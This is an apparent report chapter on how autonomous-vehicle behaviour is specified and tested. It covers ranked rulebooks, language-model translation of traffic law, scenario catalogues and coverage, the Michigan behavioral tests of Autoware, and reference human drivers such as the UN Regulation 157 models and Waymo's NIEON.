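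In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) rank the rules instead. Each rule in a rulebook scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks that rule, with zero for full compliance. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly. When the rules form a single ranked list, the program compares scores on the top rule first and moves down until it finds a difference.

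| Rule, highest first | Wait behind the van | Pass, other lane clear | Pass, car oncoming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No collision | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Don't block the road | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Don't cross a solid line | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The autonomous vehicle waits behind the van if there is an oncoming car, because waiting is better under the first rule. Once the other lane is clear, passing is better under the second rule. If the second and third rules were swapped, the vehicle would wait until the van left, however long that took.

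In Censi and colleagues' own version, the car also has room to squeeze past the obstacle without leaving its lane. Their planning software squeezed past when staying in lane ranked above keeping clear of the obstacle, and crossed the lane boundary when the order was reversed. A rulebook can also leave these two rules unranked. It then doesn't rank either maneuver against the other, and the manufacturer may choose between them.

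A patient driver might give the courier a minute to come back and then pass. A strict ranking of these three rules can't produce that behaviour, because the smallest difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on a lower one. Someone has to add a threshold, such as not counting the road as blocked until the car has waited for a minute. Censi and colleagues also let engineers give two rules equal rank and add their scores using weights, which someone has to choose, as with the threshold.

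### Who sets the ranking

The choice of ranking matters most when a crash is unavoidable. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave their planner false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards the car, which was travelling at 9.5 m/s. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave it more distance to slow down. When collisions that would be the car's fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the other vehicle at a higher speed. The second ranking protects the manufacturer from liability but makes the crash harder.

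Censi and colleagues, who worked at the driverless-car company nuTonomy, thought that national and global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. The only priority they considered beyond discussion was putting human safety first. Their software for a limited operating domain had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen priority groups.

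Courts already set priorities case by case. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, list 20 rules from German court decisions about the solid white line. A driver may not cross the line either to pass a car waiting to turn left or to identify someone who has committed a harmless offence. Another rule allows crossing "only in exceptional cases".

None of the 20 rules settles whether an abandoned delivery van is an exceptional case. A rulebook that always ranks getting past a blockage above obeying a solid line would let the autonomous car pass the van, but it would also let it pass the car waiting to turn left, which the courts forbid. The right order depends on why the lane is blocked, so the rulebook needs separate rules for different kinds of obstruction, and the autonomous car has to tell the obstructions apart.

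### Checking the rules against human drivers

Researchers test their formulas on recordings of real traffic. Maierhofer and colleagues checked their motorway rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, each recorded for several seconds. About 63% kept the safe distance, 78% obeyed the speed rule, and only 37% obeyed every rule tested. Esterle and colleagues studied merging traffic and found that drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time in a German recording and 4% in a Chinese one. In both, roughly a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind.

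A high violation rate can mean that drivers break the law or that the formula is wrong. Esterle and colleagues treat a rate close to 100% as a probable sign of a faulty formula, and they used the recordings to correct their definitions. Lower rates are harder to interpret. The motorway distance rule assumes a reaction time of only 0.3 seconds, so most of the drivers who failed it were probably following too closely.

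The stop-sign results are less clear. In the junction study by Maierhofer and colleagues, about 90% of vehicles complied, but most of the vehicles recorded never passed a stop sign, so the rate among those that did must be lower. Some drivers rolled through slowly, while others stopped on the line or just beyond it. The formula counts both as violations, though a police officer might overlook the second.

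Errors in the recordings can also create false violations. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) compared four large driving datasets and found that between 0.04% and 1.76% of road users crossed a solid line. One dataset contained vehicles apparently travelling at almost 100 m/s. It also contained vehicles that appeared to be more than 3 metres over a solid line, probably because their size or direction was recorded incorrectly.

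Even accurate recordings do not settle how closely an automated car should follow the written rules. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that drivers in Waymo's recordings often departed from both the speed limit and the safe distance. It concludes that automated cars need to know how people actually drive as well as the written rules.

### Language models as translators

Translating statutes by hand is slow and has to be redone when the law changes. *TR2MTL* (2024) was an early attempt to have a language model translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. Zin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate the 20 German rules into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and then checked every translation by hand.

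The model got 12 of the 20 right when it worked directly from the ordinary text, and 11 when it worked from a simplified, more regular form of English. It got 15 right with a prompt that divided the task into four stages: identifying who may do what, describing the traffic scene, turning the description into logic and writing the final code. All three methods failed on a rule against starting to overtake in a lane too narrow to do so without crossing the line. One method encoded a lane for traffic going "straight ahead or turning left" as a lane for traffic doing both at once.

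GPT-4.1 is an old model by late 2026, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes like these, but a better translator would not solve the problem of vague terms. Where the law requires a safe distance, GPT-4.1 wrote a condition named "safe_distance" and gave it no number. Zin and colleagues consider this faithful to the law, but a car can't use it. The statute contains no number, so the value has to come from somewhere else.

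Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, first matched 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to the road features and traffic conditions each one covers. An unaided model found 96% of the correct matches, but only 19% of the matches it proposed were correct. For example, when a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often added junctions and crossings. After the researchers trained a short prompt for each feature, 76% of the proposed matches were correct, and the model still found 95% of the right ones.

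The model then derived driving requirements for 896 combinations of features, and the researchers compared its wording with requirements they had written by hand. On a scale from 0 to 1, word overlap was 0.73 for things a car must do and 0.77 for things it must not do. The best scores from other methods were 0.36 and 0.39. This is a large improvement, but word overlap is a weak check on a legal rule because a requirement with the wrong distance can share nearly every word with the correct one.

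Jian and colleagues also used their system to monitor 20 automated vehicles from research institutions in a Chinese competition. The cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. Of the 20 systems, 85% made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, and more than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings. Experts confirmed the monitor's results. The rates don't describe ordinary driving, but the test shows that software can do this kind of check on a moving car.

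### Precision and discretion

Supporters of formal rules argue that much of the vagueness in traffic law is no longer necessary. According to Maierhofer and colleagues, the law is imprecise because courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence. Automated cars record the traffic around them, so a court or regulator could apply exact limits.

Translation also exposes conflicts in the law that human drivers have learned to handle. Under the German regulations, traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has right of way. But where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must each let one vehicle in. Esterle and colleagues found that the regulations don't make the second rule an exception to the first. Courts don't let merging drivers force their way in, and often divide the blame after a crash. Developers need to know beforehand which rule applies, and Esterle and colleagues ask lawmakers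 to clarify it.

The case against fixed rules starts from a different explanation of the vagueness. Zin and colleagues write that drafters deliberately use terms such as "reasonable distance" and "due care" so that the law can fit different circumstances. Better evidence doesn't remove the need for this flexibility. A perfect recording of the delivery van would show how long the car waited and how much room it had, but someone would still have to judge whether the situation was exceptional. The supporters' argument is therefore more convincing for following distances, where people mainly dispute measurable quantities, than for exceptions that depend on a driver's reasons.

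Some researchers want to publish traffic law in machine-readable form. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022), an academic proposal, turns each rule into a diagram of permitted steps and then into a timed automaton, a model that changes state according to events and clocks. Running several of these models together can reveal conflicting rules. Jian and colleagues instead attach legal requirements to digital maps, and have done so for more than 1,500 km of road in nine areas of the United States and China where robotaxis operate.

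A digital traffic code could give every manufacturer the same starting point, and software could check each amendment for conflicts before it took effect. Lawmakers would still have to decide which of two conflicting rules should take priority.

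## Scenario catalogues and what passing them shows

Even a precise written rule does not show how a particular car will drive, so engineers put the car into traffic situations, in a simulator or on a test track, and record what it does. A scenario catalogue is an organised list of these situations, with the values to use in each test.

### Where the scenarios come from

Crash records show which situations injure people, but they mostly describe human drivers, and software may crash where people rarely do. Recordings of everyday traffic show how often each situation occurs, but contain few crashes. Experts can add hazards that nobody has recorded, such as a lorry cutting in while low sun blinds the camera, but only those they think of. The description of the ODD then narrows the list, so a robotaxi that never leaves the city centre does not need to be tested on motorway merges.

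PEGASUS, a German research project that ended in 2019, produced the most widely used scheme for describing these situations. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* lists its six layers, which cover the shape of the road, its signs and rules, temporary changes, everything that moves, the weather and other surroundings, and digital data. A cut-in might combine a straight three-lane road, a 100 km/h limit, no roadworks, two cars, rain and an up-to-date map. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, explain that PEGASUS used the layers to break driving into manageable scenarios, then explored these in simulation, on proving grounds and on the road.

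Engineers can also generate scenarios by crossing the layers with a list of things the car must be able to do. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* lists 21 of these, including changing lanes, turning left across traffic and docking a lorry in a freight yard. Crossing "change lanes" with rain, night and fog gives a set of tests in which the car needs a larger gap than on a clear day.

The international standard ISO 34502, published in 2022, sets out a similar testing framework. It groups dangerous scenarios by whether the problem comes from other traffic (such as a car cutting in), conditions that impair the car's perception (such as glare) or conditions that make it hard to control (such as a gust of wind).

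No single organisation has recorded enough traffic to fill a catalogue for every country. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) names four existing databases: Safety Pool, StreetWise, ADScene and scenario.center. Each typically covers a limited area and has its own format. The EU-funded project SUNRISE built software that searches several databases at once, and a successor, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well the results cover a given ODD.

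### One cut-in at three levels of detail

A functional scenario describes a situation in a sentence, such as "a car in the next lane moves in front of the automated car." A logical scenario adds parameters and their ranges, such as a gap of 1 to 50 metres and a closing speed of 0 to 8 m/s. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a specific value so that testers can run it.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2026) takes its cut-in values from 11,701 real cut-ins in a public driving dataset. Its logical scenario has just two parameters, the gap and the difference in speed when the other car starts to move across. The group graded each combination by how hard the automated car must brake to avoid a collision, and used human drivers' braking to set most of the boundaries between grades.

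The table shows those grades for an automated car at 8.3 m/s (30 km/h) and another car cutting in at 3.3 m/s. The gaps come from a simplified calculation that ignores reaction time. A car closing at 5 m/s over a gap of *d* metres must brake at 25/(2*d*) m/s² to avoid contact.

| Grade | Braking needed | Gap at a closing speed of 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 0.27 m/s² | Over 46 m |
| Low risk | 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² | 6.4 to 46 m |
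| Medium risk | 1.96 to 4.41 m/s² | 2.8 to 6.4 m |
| High risk | 4.41 to 7.06 m/s² | 1.8 to 2.8 m |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 m/s² | Under 1.8 m |

One concrete test might have a gap of 4 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s. The car has to brake at 3.1 m/s², which makes this a medium-risk case. Liu and colleagues omit trivial cases, which show little, and infeasible ones, which no car could pass. They place the remaining tests more densely where the risk is higher.

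This concrete test leaves out much of what happens in a real cut-in. The other car holds a constant speed, follows a smooth sine curve into the lane and doesn't react to the automated car. The test has no third vehicle, and the limit of 7.06 m/s² assumes a dry road.

### Ten billion tests for one scenario

A more realistic cut-in needs more parameters. Ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion combinations, a hundred times as many as in the parked-vehicle scene. At ten seconds a test, a thousand simulators would need a little over three years to run them all for one scenario and one version of the software.

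The simplest way to cut the number of tests is to sample values at random, at the frequencies they have in real traffic. The results then apply directly to that traffic, but nearly all the tests are easy. Drivers in the Michigan group's data braked harder than 4.41 m/s² in about one cut-in in a hundred, so a thousand random tests would include about ten that called for braking that hard.

Another way to test the car is to search for failures, using each result to choose the next test. If the car stops two metres short of the other vehicle, the test software narrows the gap or raises the closing speed, and continues until the car crashes. This finds faults quickly, but it does not produce a crash rate, because the search does not account for how often each situation occurs. It can also produce crashes that no driver could have avoided.

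In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) avoid testing cars in situations where a crash is unavoidable. They use the car's measured braking and acceleration to work out the tightest situations in which a safe response still exists. They tested four open-source systems this way and found accidents, software failures and traffic violations in all of them. The accidents happened mainly when a car switched from approaching a junction cautiously to driving through it, having overestimated how fast it could accelerate or brake.

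Importance sampling combines the search for danger with real-world frequencies by making dangerous events more common in simulation and then correcting for the increase. Suppose that another driver cuts in dangerously in one encounter out of 30,000, and the simulator raises this to one in ten. These cut-ins are now 3,000 times as frequent, so each resulting crash counts as 1/3,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is still right on average, provided that the original figure of one in 30,000 was right.

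Op den Camp and de Gelder extend this to a total for the whole ODD. For each scenario, they multiply how often it occurs by the probability of a crash and by how badly the crash would hurt people, then add up the results across all scenarios. If a hard cut-in happens every 10,000 km and the car crashes in one in 1,000 of them, that scenario contributes one crash every 10 million km. If the cut-in really happens every 1,000 km, the contribution is ten times as high, and more simulation will not reveal the error in the frequency.

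### What coverage figures count

A developer who has run a million tests still needs to show that they were the right tests. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD. Nobody has a complete list of these, so every practical measure of coverage counts something else.

| What the measure counts | What it leaves out |
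|---|---|
| Single factors: whether the tests include rain, darkness and each speed | Rain and darkness together |
| Pairs or triples of values | Failures that need four or more conditions at once |
| Types of traffic conflict, from a checklist | How severe each one was, and conflicts that are not on the checklist |
| Patterns of vehicles and lanes, drawn as graphs | Weather, light and patterns that nobody has defined |

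According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, most coverage arguments consider one factor at a time, or at most combinations of two or three. This saves a lot of work. With ten parameters at ten values each, about 120 well-chosen tests cover every pair of values, but only about 1% of the possible combinations of four values. If the car fails only when a short pedestrian in dark clothes crosses a wet road at night, the tests will probably miss the failure, even though they achieve 100% pair coverage.

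Yildiz and colleagues, who work at Stanford University and the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, use a checklist of 95 conflict types from a large American study of ordinary driving. People label ten-second clips from the car's cameras by the types of conflict they contain. An AI model trained on these labels produces more, and a smaller model learns from those. The coverage figure therefore depends on the models' accuracy. False labels can hide gaps in the data, and missed conflicts can make it look as if a type is missing when it isn't.

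Mühlenstädt and Bause represent a traffic scene as a graph, in which each point is a vehicle and each line shows that one vehicle is following, beside or facing another. Software then checks which of a set of standard patterns appear in the data. In a second method, a neural network places similar graphs close together so that engineers can look for unusual scenes and areas with few examples. The graphs can represent any number of vehicles, which a fixed list of parameters can't, but by default each graph shows a single moment.

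### Estimating what nobody has seen

None of these measures shows how many scenario types are missing from the catalogue. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from their wartime codebreaking, gives a partial answer. It estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of encounters.

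Suppose a fleet has recorded 100,000 encounters and sorted them into types, 200 of which have appeared only once. The number of types seen only once indicates how often new ones still appear, so the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 200 in 100,000, or 0.2%. If the fleet has 10,000 encounters a day, about 20 of tomorrow's would be of types it has not recorded before.

The estimate gives the share of future encounters that will be of a new type, but not how many types are missing or how dangerous they are. It also depends on how finely engineers sort the encounters. If they put children on scooters and children on foot into the same type, the figure can fall without any change in the car or the traffic. The estimate applies only to the kind of driving that produced the data, so a figure from a year in Phoenix is a poor guide to a winter in Boston. New types also go uncounted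 when the software mislabels them, for example by recording a kangaroo as a pedestrian.

### A test by outsiders

Most developers test their own cars and publish little about their methods. The Michigan group designed a test that an outside body can run without seeing a car's software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing standards, including ISO 34502, focus on the vehicle's own functions and don't adequately cover its effect on surrounding traffic. For example, a car that brakes hard to avoid one crash may cause another behind it.

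One of the test's two parts, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a human driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a cut-in or turning left across oncoming traffic. The skills involve crash types that made up 63.3% of crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. The group ran 783 cases three times each, and one collision was enough to fail that skill.

In the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, instead of working through fixed cases. The track has traffic lights, roundabouts and a main road. The simulated drivers sometimes fail to notice a neighbouring vehicle, as people do, and importance sampling makes dangerous moments more frequent.

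The group applied both parts to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and published results in 2025 and October 2026. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills both times, but not the same six. The earlier figures in the table come from *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

| Skill | 2025: cases failed | 2026: runs with a collision |
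|---|---|---|
| Respond to a cut-in | 14 of 46 | 0 of 108 |
| Respond to a car drifting over from the next lane | 7 of 46 | 0 of 108 |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 0 of 53 | 7 of 273 |
| Join a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 8 of 120 |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 26 of 33 | 78 of 99 |

Between the two versions, the group changed how it chose cases, and the software may also have changed. The left-turn result is the most worrying, because a perfect score on 53 cases would have led to certification of a skill that a later set of 91 cases showed to be faulty.

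A pass is also weak evidence that the car drives well. Autoware over-reacted in about four-fifths of the cut-in runs it passed, and over-reacting could cause a rear-end crash in real traffic. The group reports such behaviour separately from the pass mark.

In the second part, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps and crashed an estimated once every 330 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 330,000 miles. The laps also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. In one small roundabout, Autoware froze when another vehicle was in a particular position, a bug that its developers then fixed. It also stopped at a green light for a car facing a red one, because its prediction software didn't account for traffic lights.

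The thousandfold difference is inexact. The group offers the simulated human drivers' crash rate, 2.93 per million miles against 3.00 in reality, as evidence that the simulator is faithful. But it had adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to match Michigan crash records, so the close agreement mainly shows that the adjustment worked. The calculation also left out laps in which the car got stuck. The simulator gave Autoware the true position of every vehicle, so the test measured only its decisions, not its perception. These problems are too small to change the conclusion about a system that crashes about a thousand times as often as human drivers. They would matter much more for a car close to human performance, which is the kind a regulator would have to judge.

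The group also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software version 12.5.5 on the real track. A dummy car turned across its path in five tests, and a dummy child stepped into the road in five more. The Tesla used its own sensors and passed all ten. This shows that the method works on a commercial car, but ten tests are weak evidence about the car itself. Even if the tests had been a random sample, a car that failed one test in four would pass all ten about 6% of the time.

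### Passing a hard case and failing an easier one

Any conclusion from a set of passes needs an assumption about the cases nobody ran. Liu and colleagues assume that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and that the range of similar cases this covers is smaller when the case is harder. In the cut-in example they even set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. Their 95% confidence that the car has the skill therefore depends on an assumption that the test does not check.

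In their 2024 study, Li and colleagues made the bolder assumption that success in the most critical cases implies success in less critical ones, which would allow far fewer tests. This seems reasonable, since a car that can merge into a short gap should manage a long one.

The same team's next study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), undermines it. The study tested systems in which a neural network handles most or all of the steps from camera image to driving decision. One of them, InterFuser, changed lanes with another car approaching from 25 metres behind. When a stationary vehicle was just beyond the point of the lane change, all five runs were safe. When that vehicle was 240 metres further on, which should have been easier, three of the five runs ended in a crash. In most crashes of this kind, the approaching car hit InterFuser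 after the lane change, so who was at fault is debatable, but the extra room clearly did not make the manoeuvre safer.

InterFuser also did well in the critical traffic-light tests, in which a car has to clear the junction before the lights change, passing 28 of the 30 cases. Li and colleagues then found that it drove straight through red lights. It had passed because it kept driving whatever the colour of the light, and an ordinary test of stopping at a red light would have caught this.

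MILE, another of the four systems, had no accidents in the lane-change tests, but it could not change lanes even on an empty road.

Results can also vary between runs of the same test. Li and colleagues ran each case five times, partly because the simulator can produce slightly different sensor data from the same situation. In one merging case, InterFuser's five runs produced four different outcomes. The team's findings also differed greatly from the systems' results on the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark that uses the same simulator. The benchmark did not reveal hazards that the critical cases exposed, and it did not separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

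Conventional driving systems, like neural networks, can fail in easy scenarios. In the 2025 Michigan tests, Autoware, a conventional system made of separate modules, braked late and too gently and hit a pedestrian who had started to cross 14.7 metres ahead. The group graded this case as low risk. Liu and colleagues also cite research which found that more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A catalogue made up of extreme cases would leave out the ordinary conditions in which most of these crashes happened.

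### Misleading simulators and familiar tests

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who developed RSS, object that a simulator validated for one driving policy may mislead for another, because other drivers respond to how a car behaves. Suppose engineers check a simulator against recordings of a car that always waits for a long gap, and find that the simulated drivers behave realistically around it. The next version of the software pushes into shorter gaps. Nobody has recorded whether people brake for such a car, ignore it or speed up to block it, so the simulator's crash rate for the new version could be badly wrong.

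Critics also object that developers can fit a system to the test. A developer who knows that every cut-in follows a sine curve at constant speed can build a car that handles only that kind of cut-in. This can happen without cheating. If engineers fix each failure and rerun the same catalogue, the car will eventually pass, whether or not it has improved at anything else.

Hidden tests are the obvious remedy, though only a partial one. If an examiner draws 300 cases at random from a large secret set and the car passes them all, the examiner has good reason to think it would fail fewer than 1% of the set. Randomised traffic works similarly, and the Michigan group gives this as a reason its simulated laps are hard to game. But each failure the examiner reports gives the developer something to fix, so the examiner needs new cases for the next attempt. Secrecy also does not help with scenarios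 that are missing from the set.

Op den Camp and de Gelder want evidence that each simulation tool is fit for its purpose before anyone relies on its results. This applies to the scenario database, the method of choosing values, and the models of sensors, vehicles and people. Repeating the check whenever the driving policy changes would only partly answer the first objection, because engineers need recordings of how people react to the new policy, and those don't exist until a car using it has driven among people.

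Track tests provide some of the missing evidence, because the tyres, brakes and sensors are real. Engineers can run the same case in the simulator and on the track, and if the results match, they have more reason to trust the simulator on similar cases. The Michigan group drove a real Lincoln with Autoware around Mcity among virtual vehicles and saw crashes consistent with those in simulation. In one, a virtual car ran a red light and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. But the Lincoln also received the true positions of the other vehicles, so the agreement doesn't cover perception. Track tests also can't show how human drivers would react, because the other road users are dummies or software.

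Driving on public roads is the only test that includes everything at once. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed the known ways of reducing road testing. They found missing steps or other substantial shortcomings in every one and concluded that none could fully replace it.

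## Using a model human driver as the standard

A crash in a test does not always count against the car. The Michigan group left out cut-ins that no car could handle, but in less extreme cases somebody has to decide which crashes the car should have avoided. One way is to build a reference driver, a mathematical model of a human driver, and run it through the same simulated scenario. If the model avoids the crash, the car must avoid it too. This method requires modeling a good driver instead of writing down the right response to every situation.

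### The two drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, from 2021, was the first global regulation for approving ADSs, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022). It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on a motorway at up to 130 km/h and can ask a human to take over. The car must limit risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver".

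An annex describes two models of such a driver, which authorities can use as guidance. They apply when another car cuts in, when the car ahead brakes, or when the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower vehicle. Both models can brake but not steer.

The first model came from Japan, where trained drivers performed emergency stops to supply its values, according to Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, set out how it responds to a cut-in:

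1. It ignores the other car while that car stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane.
2. Once the other car leaves this zone, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is under 2 seconds.
4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² and stays there.

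The other model, the fuzzy safety model, predicts the paths of both cars and calculates two scores between 0 and 1, instead of using a fixed trigger of this kind. One score measures how far the situation falls short of careful, defensive driving, and the other measures how close it is to a crash. When only the first score is above zero, the model brakes gently, increasing to at most 4 m/s² as the score rises. When the second score is also above zero, it can brake at up to 6 m/s².

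### Sorting one cut-in

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a car in the next lane, travelling at 20 m/s, cuts quickly in front of it. The gap initially closes at 10 m/s. It shrinks by 11.5 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the Japanese model brakes, by 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by another 3.9 metres before the two speeds match. To avoid a crash, the model therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres when the other car leaves its zone.

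If the gap is 25 metres, the model avoids the crash with 4 metres to spare. A crash from that distance is preventable, so an automated car fails if it crashes. If the gap is 15 metres, the model hits the other car at a relative speed of about 33 km/h. That crash is unpreventable, and the automated car only has to make it less severe.

Engineers repeat this for every combination of speed and gap that recorded traffic suggests is reasonably foreseeable. The border between preventable and unpreventable crashes in these results is the pass mark. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the border is a gap of about 9 metres, and at 20 m/s it is about 55 metres.

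The pass mark can be well below what a machine could do. In the first example, a computer that reacted in half a second and braked as hard as the model driver would need only 14.5 metres, so it could avoid the crash from 15 metres that the standard allows. As Nolte and colleagues note, the regulation acknowledges that an ADS could prevent some crashes that a competent human could not.

The border is also sensitive to timing. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, each tenth of a second of delay moves it by a metre.

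### The UN models against real drivers

Authorities were already using the regulation, but Olleja and colleagues found no published test of either model on crashes or near-crashes, so they ran one. They took 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each one, another car cut in abruptly and the driver braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash.

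| Compared with the human driver, the model | Japanese model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, without a crash | 4 | 0 |

When the Japanese model braked, it typically did so half a second later than the human driver. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 5 metres in that time, so using the model as the standard would allow crashes that these drivers could have avoided. In all three of the model's crashes, the other car was moving sideways fast. The model does not factor in sideways speed, and its delay is 1.15 seconds however urgent the situation is. Human drivers often respond to earlier signs. They braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane in 63% of the cases, whereas the model did so in only 35% of the cases where it braked.

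The fuzzy model typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the human. In five cases it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car still two lanes away. In everyday German motorway traffic, Mattas and colleagues had already seen it respond to vehicles that never left their lane.

Olleja and colleagues conclude that the Japanese model seems neither competent nor careful, and that the fuzzy model may be too careful. An overly careful model can make the pass mark unfairly strict. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts slightly, then cuts in sharply a second or two later. The fuzzy model slows down when the car drifts, so it avoids the crash. A good human driver would probably ignore the drift and might then be unable to avoid the car.

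The Japanese model's error is more dangerous because it can allow certification of cars that crash in situations where people don't. A strict pass mark mainly creates more work for manufacturers, though a car that copied the fuzzy model's early braking could annoy its passengers and surprise the driver behind.

The comparison favours the humans, because a near-crash is by definition a crash that the driver avoided. This bias is probably small, because only three of the 685 events in the researchers' initial search were crashes. Two-thirds of the 38 drivers were also under 35, so the group was not especially experienced.

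### Waymo's attentive driver

The robotaxi company Waymo has its own reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents someone who is sober and always looking at the danger. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that no such person exists, because every driver sometimes looks away from the road. NIEON is more consistent than a real driver, but its reaction times come from people who were watching the road.

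Those reaction times vary with the situation. Waymo's researchers mark when another road user first does something surprising and when the need to act becomes clear. They then fit a line to recordings of attentive drivers, who respond faster when these two moments are close together. For example, drivers respond quickly when a car ahead suddenly brakes hard, and later when a danger develops slowly (Waymo, 2022). Olleja and colleagues recommend considering this approach for future reference drivers because the Japanese model's fixed delay was one of its main faults.

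NIEON can also steer. The simulator runs it once braking in a straight line, once braking while swerving left, and once braking while swerving right. It then keeps the best result. A real driver has to choose one maneuver without knowing how the others would turn out.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared NIEON with Waymo's software in reconstructions of fatal crashes. Waymo first released the study in 2022, so it describes old software. The researchers began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know the work was for Waymo, reconstructed the crashes that had enough surviving records. The researchers then excluded lorries, roads with high speed limits and other unsuitable cases, which left 72 crashes with 91 drivers whom the software could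 replace.

Of these drivers, 52 had made the first mistake, for example by running a red light. The software did not repeat any of these mistakes. The other 39 drivers had to respond to someone else's mistake. In 20 of those cases the software avoided the crash without an emergency manoeuvre, and in three another vehicle hit it from behind and nothing it could have done would have helped. In the remaining 16 it had to brake hard or swerve, and Scanlon and colleagues used NIEON only in these cases.

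| Result in the 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided at junctions | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Other crashes avoided | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| All crashes avoided | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes is weak evidence, because the software would have come out ahead in both cases one time in four by chance alone. The injury results are more convincing. The software had a lower injury risk than NIEON in all six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid, mainly because it reacted sooner. In three of the six, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before impact.

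Waymo also uses NIEON as a pass mark before it opens a new service. For San Francisco and central Phoenix, Kusano and colleagues ran more than 13,000 scenarios, nearly half of them involving pedestrians or cyclists, and sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. In every group, the software had to have no more collisions than NIEON and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. It passed, though it did not have to match NIEON in every scenario, partly because NIEON always gets the best of its three manoeuvres.

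Engineers can make this test harder or easier by changing how fast NIEON reacts. Waymo uses a faster NIEON for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, which is sensible because a collision is more likely to injure them. But Waymo then decides how good the model human is, in addition to making the model, the simulator and the software being tested.

### Who checks the model human

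The people who know most about modelling drivers often work for the companies whose cars would be judged against the models. Four Waymo employees co-wrote *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which presents a newer model of how people avoid crashes, and Waymo paid for part of the work at Delft University of Technology. These ties do not make the models wrong, but they are a good reason for outsiders to test NIEON on near-crashes, as Olleja and colleagues did with the UN models.

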